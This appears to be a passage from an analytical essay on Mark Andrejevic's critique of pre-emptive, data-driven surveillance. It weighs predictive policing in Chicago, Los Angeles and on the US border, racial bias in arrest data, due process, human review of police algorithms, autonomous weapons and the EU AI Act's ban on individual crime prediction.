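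In 2022 sheriff's deputies in Texas held a man for more than an hour after he made an overnight business trip towards the border. They searched his car and found nothing. The deputy who stopped him said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". A former agent in California told Tau and Burke that he found contraband 85 per cent of the time once he learned which patterns to look for. But a former official in another sector knew of no successful case based on plate patterns alone. Without published figures, nobody outside the agency can tell whose experience is more typical.

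In September 2026, 404 Media revealed in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* that Border Patrol has units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. The teams analyse financial activity and other data, and give local police the names of people who are not suspected of any particular crime.

Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes a case that began in May, when an analyst reviewed a man's arrest record and what the analyst called "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". The analyst sent this to a Montana highway patrol sergeant, who stopped the man and gave an obstructed licence plate as the reason. Prosecutors charged the man with drunk or drugged driving and later with intending to sell marijuana found in the vehicle.

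The reporters found teams in two of the agency's twenty sectors, one on the Canadian border and one on the Mexican border. The agency would not say whether there are others, what financial data it uses or whether it gets warrants for that data. *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, published in October by the privacy organisation EPIC, called on lawmakers to rein in the practice. The agency told Tau and Burke that strict policies and constitutional protections govern its licence-plate programme.

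These programmes match much of what Andrejevic described in 2017. Agents watch covertly, and they have to record everybody's journeys to know which are unusual. They don't need to know why a driver took a particular road. But the stops are hardly pre-emptive, because agents use prediction to find drugs or cash they suspect are already in the car, not to stop a future crime. Deterrence hasn't gone away either. A sheriff in Arizona told Tau and Burke that federal border grants help his deputies put "deterrence behind" the message "Don't come here".

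### Race and the making of the data

Andrejevic calls the ideal behind this kind of surveillance "postsubjective". With complete enough data, a system would no longer have to deal with the gaps and inconsistencies of human minds. One objection draws on the work of Simone Browne, a scholar of Black studies, who argues in *Dark Matters* (2015) that modern surveillance has roots in slavery. Browne notes that Bentham sailed on a ship with enslaved young Black women below deck on his way to Russia, where he wrote his letters on the panopticon. She also describes the lantern laws of eighteenth-century New York, which required enslaved Black and Indigenous people to carry a light after dark unless a white person was with them.

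If Browne is right, police have always watched particular groups, not the population in general. An account of how data replaces the person will then miss whom they were watching when they created the data.

Chicago is strong evidence for this. In the RAND evaluation, 77 per cent of the people on the heat list were African-American, in a city where about a third of residents were. The disparity was already in the arrest records, since African-Americans made up no larger a share of the list than of the 17,754 other arrestees with similar links, and the inspector general found that the racial make-up of the scores matched that of the city's arrests.

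The model also counted an arrest against someone even if a court had acquitted them. It gave no score to a person with a gunshot wound but no arrest record, although it was meant to identify people at risk of a shooting. When the programme ended, the ACLU of Illinois said that the databases had disproportionately covered people of colour and that the police should never have used them.

The evidence on PredPol is more mixed. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Police following the results would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. The simulation used drug crimes, which police mostly discover by looking for them. The Los Angeles trial used burglary and car crime, which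 victims usually report, so its forecasts depended less on where officers had already been, though underreporting can still distort such data.

PredPol's own researchers later compared arrests on algorithm days and analyst days in the Los Angeles trial. The share of arrests in each racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two. This is evidence that the software did not make arrests more unequal than they already were. It can't show that the arrests were fair, because the analysts' maps may have had the same bias.

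The only evidence on the Border Patrol comes from individual cases. In February 2025 police in Texas stopped a driver who was taking parcels from immigrant families in South Carolina to the Mexican border. They had received a tip that the truck might contain contraband. They found none, but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from Latino customers who were used to paying in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges. A search for cash and trips to the border can pick out people like these without using ethnicity as a criterion.

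Andrejevic's own 2017 article contains some of the material for this objection. He quotes Rapping's description of the criminals on *Cops* as "incorrigibly 'other' and 'alien'", but uses it to explain why people lost faith in deterrence, without asking whom viewers pictured as criminals. The objection counts against the word "postsubjective", because the arrest records used for Chicago's scores came from officers' judgments about whom to stop, but it doesn't refute his claim that a forecast can work without the target's knowledge.

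## What does he fear for due process and politics, and what could protect them?

Andrejevic fears for due process, the principle that the state must follow fair procedures before it punishes someone or takes away their freedom. He fears that authorities will act against people for things they haven't done, because of correlations that nobody can explain or challenge. People also can't dispute a forecast they don't know about. He worries about politics too, because if every predicted threat needs an immediate response, nobody has time to argue about the response or ask what is causing the threat.

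These problems can occur separately. A secret watch list can be unfair to the people on it even in a country that debates crime at length, and a government can rush into a war without denying anyone a hearing.

### Trial, sentence and execution at once

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets using criteria that programmers set beforehand, without a person judging the individual case. In his 2015 essay, Andrejevic describes such weapons as "trying, sentencing, condemning and executing all at once". A court takes these steps one at a time, which leaves room for a defence, an appeal or a change of mind. Andrejevic connects this lack of individual judgment with an old legal fantasy of a law that could apply itself, so that no judge would have to decide whether a case falls under it.

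The comparison with a court is loose, because soldiers don't give the enemy a trial either, and the laws of war allow them to kill enemy fighters who have committed no crime. The remark has more force when it is unclear who counts as a fighter. In 2013 Senator Rand Paul asked whether the US president could use an armed drone to kill an American on American soil. Attorney General Eric Holder answered that the president could not if the American was "not engaged in combat". Andrejevic thinks a lot depends on the word "combat", since drone strikes had already spread beyond battlefields. Without a defined battlefield, he argues, a combatant can be anyone whom the authorities consider a threat, past or future. Fitzgerald quotes the scholar Lucy Suchman, who says more harshly that the apparatus behind such strikes normalises "unaccountable acts of extrajudicial assassination".

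Andrejevic's civilian examples are closer to the cases courts normally handle. The US Department of Homeland Security funded research into sensors that would detect "malintent", an intention to do harm, from signs such as heart rate, breathing and eye movements. A traveller whose pulse was racing from a fear of flying could explain this only if someone told them that their pulse was the problem. He also cites Finnish research that found repeated violence was 13 times as common among people who carried a particular pair of genes. He expects predictive systems to take in genetic data eventually, though he doesn't say that any police force was using such data.

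States already act on predictions about individuals. Judges refuse bail to defendants they think will commit another crime, and courts issue restraining orders to stop violence before it happens. These measures can be fair when the person hears the claim against them and can dispute it before a judge. Acting early violates due process when the person has no real chance to answer.

Andrejevic's argument suggests that data mining will remove this chance, because the patterns it finds may be impossible to reverse-engineer. People can't know in advance which facts about them will matter, so he considers informed consent to data collection largely meaningless. He describes a divide between people who can use the correlations and people who are sorted by them.

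The American policing cases point to a more ordinary obstacle, secrecy. PredPol's equation is simple enough for an expert witness to explain to a jury. Drivers stopped on a Border Patrol tip have trouble contesting the prediction because the officer cites a traffic offence and may never mention the prediction. A judge can deal with this by ordering disclosure, but disclosure helps much less if even the people who run a system can't explain its output.

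That second problem may grow as police adopt more complex tools. In *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, Watford (2026) describes American departments using AI to search body-camera footage, jail calls and case files. Legal scholars and civil liberties advocates warned that this could make evidence harder to challenge in court. Cris Moore, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Watford that the speed of adoption "makes it hard for the legal community to keep up". These warnings are expert opinion and don't show how trials have turned out.

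### Senator Boxer and the root causes

Andrejevic's main example of the political problem is a January 2015 interview in which Amy Goodman of *Democracy Now!* asked the Californian senator Barbara Boxer about a resolution to authorise military force against Islamic State. Goodman suggested that earlier military action had helped the group to grow, and asked whether Boxer had reservations about further action. Boxer replied that you don't sit back while people are cutting off the heads of Americans.

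Goodman wanted to examine the role of Saudi Arabia, an American ally, and asked about cutting off support for the group. She said she wasn't proposing to do nothing. Boxer said she would leave the root causes to Goodman: "my people are threatened, so I'm going to take action". Andrejevic notes that Boxer treated diplomacy and explanation as inaction. Boxer also promised never to vote for "boots on the ground", which he takes as a sign that striking from a distance had made force seem to require no sacrifice. He concludes that pre-emption means "the foreclosure of politics altogether".

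Boxer uses urgency to avoid a question in this exchange, but it is a poor example of pre-emption. Islamic State had already murdered hostages and seized territory, so she didn't need a forecast to know that it was dangerous. No algorithm was involved, and politicians used emergencies to shut down arguments long before there were any. The Senate was also deliberating about the war, however badly. Andrejevic adds the idea of pure imminence, under which any predictable threat counts as urgent. If officials accepted that idea, they could give Boxer's answer every day, even about threats that are still years away.

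Andrejevic also thinks the public is arguing about the wrong kind of surveillance. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help it unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. According to the *New York Times*, the dispute seemed to attract more public attention than Edward Snowden's revelations about the mass collection of phone records. Andrejevic suggests people still imagine surveillance as an investigator going through somebody's belongings. They find it harder to object to a search for patterns in everyone's records, and there is too much data for even experts to check the results themselves.

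Automation could also take over political choices. Andrejevic and colleagues mention an MIT researcher's proposal for software that would identify whom people want to vote for without their having to learn about the candidates. In *Will smart machines strip humans' social skills?* (2019), Andrejevic had warned that automation promises to relieve people of "the decisions that embody and reproduce our social and political commitments". Voting software trained on a person's past can't take account of an argument that person hasn't heard yet.

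### Could a forecast direct work on causes?

Andrejevic argues that forecasting leads officials to ask whether they have enough data to predict crime, instead of why it happens. When the causes go unaddressed, crimes continue, and each one becomes a reason for more surveillance.

But a forecast doesn't have to lead to a police patrol. PredPol took some of its mathematics from seismology. Seismologists can't say when the next earthquake will strike, but they can estimate where strong shaking is likely, and governments have used those estimates to require stronger buildings. Making buildings stronger takes decades and deals with the conditions that turn an earthquake into a disaster.

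A city could use crime forecasts in a similar way. Most of PredPol's squares in one Los Angeles division were still on the map a month later, which is long enough to repair street lights or send youth workers. HunchLab, the rival program that drew on many kinds of data, showed that thieves in Philadelphia stole cars more often near schools. Andrejevic points out that police can act on such a correlation without asking why it exists. They could also investigate the reason, which might interest schools as well as police.

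A map can show where thefts cluster, but not whether a new youth club would reduce them. To find that out, someone needs an idea about what causes the thefts and a way to test it. A program that predicts only half a day ahead is also little help in planning schools or jobs.

The effect of a forecast depends on who receives it and what they can do about it. A police commander can send officers but can't build housing. Andrejevic and colleagues describe how British police took up data analysis during a decade of cuts to public services, partly in the hope of doing more with less. The cuts would have reduced funding for work on the causes of crime even without the software. So the British case supports the claim that forecasting can make it easier for a government to accept leaving that work undone, which is weaker than the claim that forecasting displaces it.

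### Judgement at two British police organisations

The same study looked at how police staff dealt with these systems in practice. The researchers combined documents with interviews with senior managers and frontline staff, drawing on two earlier research projects.

In 2012, for example, the National Domestic Extremism and Disorder Intelligence Unit, part of the Metropolitan Police's counter-terrorism operation, set up a team to analyse social media before and during protests and other events. The team searched posts for words that might suggest a threat, and tried to estimate how many people would come, where they would gather and what mood the crowd was in. Its results went into a hub alongside databases and reports from human sources.

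The other case was Avon and Somerset Police, in south-west England, which began testing a data visualisation program called Qlik Sense in 2016. The force later built more than thirty applications with it. Some mapped crime or assessed the risk posed by offenders, and others measured staff performance. The force combined its own records with outside data, such as weather models and demographic statistics.

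In both places, staff insisted that people made the decisions. A manager called the social media analysis "one tool in the tool-box". Staff in Avon and Somerset described the model as support for professional judgement, to be used with referrals and intelligence reports. "The model doesn't get it right every time," one manager said. Several thought officers knew things about people and places that the data couldn't capture.

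The way the force organised work around the software made this independence harder to exercise. Frontline staff in Avon and Somerset who went against the model had to record and explain their decision. Managers traced gaps in the data back to individual officers, and the force trained staff to enter information in a form that suited the system. A central team sent analyses to other teams around the clock.

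If officers have to explain themselves only when they go against the model, agreeing with it becomes the easier and safer choice. It is still reasonable to ask why they ignored a warning, since they may have done so out of laziness or prejudice. But an officer who overrules a high-risk score may also have to answer for whatever the offender does next, while overruling a low-risk score is unlikely to draw much criticism if nothing happens. A force could correct some of this by asking officers for reasons whether they follow the model or overrule it.

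Nevada planned a similar arrangement for contested decisions at its employment department, where AI would draft a recommendation and at least one human referee would review it. A referee who agreed would sign it, while one who disagreed would revise it and the department would investigate the discrepancy. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) raises the possibility that the software will produce plausible reasons that referees then rubber-stamp. The plan makes that more likely, since only disagreement leads to an investigation.

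Andrejevic and colleagues conclude that a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or approves the system's recommendations, can make a system look legitimate without controlling it. They borrow the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" to describe how this person absorbs the blame when the system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The officers in the study were responsible both for supplying the model with data and for its mistakes.

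The same person can still be a real check on the software. Interviews are good evidence of how staff regarded it, but weaker evidence of how often they overruled it. To find out whether human review was a real check or a formality, a researcher would need the records Avon and Somerset required when staff departed from the software's output, and information about what happened after each departure.

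### Does the friction undercut the theory?

In Andrejevic's cascade, automated collection leads to automated response, but in both British cases people stayed between the two and wanted to remain there. Andrejevic and colleagues think this friction shows how full pre-emption breaks down in real institutions, though it also looks like evidence against him. They were describing where the logic of pre-emption would lead if someone could carry it through, which they think nobody can.

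This answer is consistent with his earlier work, but it makes the theory hard to test because opposite outcomes both fit it. If a police force automates a decision, it is following the logic of pre-emption, and if it keeps a person in charge, it shows that the logic can't be completed.

The two cases also can't show that full pre-emption is impossible. Avon and Somerset mostly used Qlik Sense to rank risks and allocate staff, not to catch a thief at the car door. The force never tried to automate its response, so its experience can't show that the attempt would fail. A better argument for impossibility, which doesn't depend on interviews with police officers, is that no system can record everything that might matter.

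Andrejevic and colleagues make one testable prediction in the study, suggesting that the human role may be temporary, like "training wheels for full automation". Officers who have always worked with the software may never acquire the experience they would need to question it, and any who do question it risk blame. If officers kept overruling such systems at a steady rate for years, and were often right to, that would count against the prediction and support the use of human review as a safeguard.

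### What slowness means

Andrejevic and colleagues call their alternative "slowness", by which they mean the time people need to judge a case, disagree about it and imagine doing something else. They don't want everything to take longer, and they accept that fast technology can serve slow purposes, but all politics is slow compared with an immediate response.

They also argue that pre-emption is closer to standing still than to speed, and illustrate this with Arthur C. Clarke's story "The Nine Billion Names of God". Tibetan monks believe the purpose of the universe is to list every possible name of God, and they hire two programmers to help. When the computer finishes the list, the stars begin to go out. A system that had dealt with every possible future in advance would likewise leave nothing for anyone to decide. Predicting from past data adds to the problem because it usually means assuming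 that the future will resemble the past.

Andrejevic and colleagues explain why deliberation matters, but they don't say which decisions need more time, how much they need or who should be able to insist on it. They also don't explain what police should do with a credible warning of an attack that night. They warn against using a single remedy in every setting, and quote the media scholar Sarah Sharma's point that more time won't solve material inequality.

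Slowness is also a better answer to the political problem than to the due process one. A committee could spend six months deciding whether to put someone on a secret list, and the person would be no better able to object. To object, they would need to know that the list exists, see the reasons for their inclusion and have someone independent hear their reply, all of which takes time.

Even in politics, extra time helps only if people use it to deliberate. Some of Andrejevic's recent work is relevant here, although it is more about news and civic life than automated decisions. Monash University lists his project with Zala Volcic on Australians' media use and civic attitudes, and a 2025 article they wrote with others, *No Media literacy without civic literacy*. In *The fact of the meta* (January 2025), Andrejevic reported on an Australian survey in which people who relied on social media for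 news tended to have less regard for traditional civic values than people who relied on newspapers and non-commercial broadcasters. A survey like this can't show that social media caused the difference, since people who care less about civic life may prefer to get their news from social media.

### Legal limits in Europe and at the UN

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, addresses part of the due process concern. It bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act's preamble links it to the presumption of innocence and the principle that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. This principle is close to Andrejevic's objection to punishing people for a correlation.

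The ban has an exception for systems that support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime. That assessment must already rest on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity, so an officer's approval alone isn't enough. The word "solely" gives police more room to avoid the ban, because they could combine a profile with other information and argue that the ban no longer covers the system. Separate rules in the Act, which start later, class many such systems as high-risk and require human oversight of them. The British study gives reason to question what that oversight will involve.

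The ban covers only predictions about individuals, so PredPol's maps, which made forecasts about places, would have been legal. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it doesn't bind British or American police at home. It also doesn't require anyone to spend money on addressing the causes of crime.

Rules on autonomous weapons have taken longer. In 2014 Michael Møller, who headed the UN's Geneva office, urged a conference on "killer robots" to take "pre-emptive action" and keep the decision to end life under human control. Andrejevic enjoyed the idea of pre-empting pre-emption. UN talks on these weapons began in Geneva that year but have not produced a binding treaty. A group of governmental experts has been working on a text, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

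In his 2015 essay, Andrejevic distinguishes autonomous weapons from others by who or what makes the final decision to fire. A rule requiring a person to make that decision would prohibit weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. It might do nothing about AI-assisted targeting with only a brief human check, which Israeli officers have described in accounts of the war in Gaza. To cover that, the rule would have to specify what the person must be able to check and how much time they must have.
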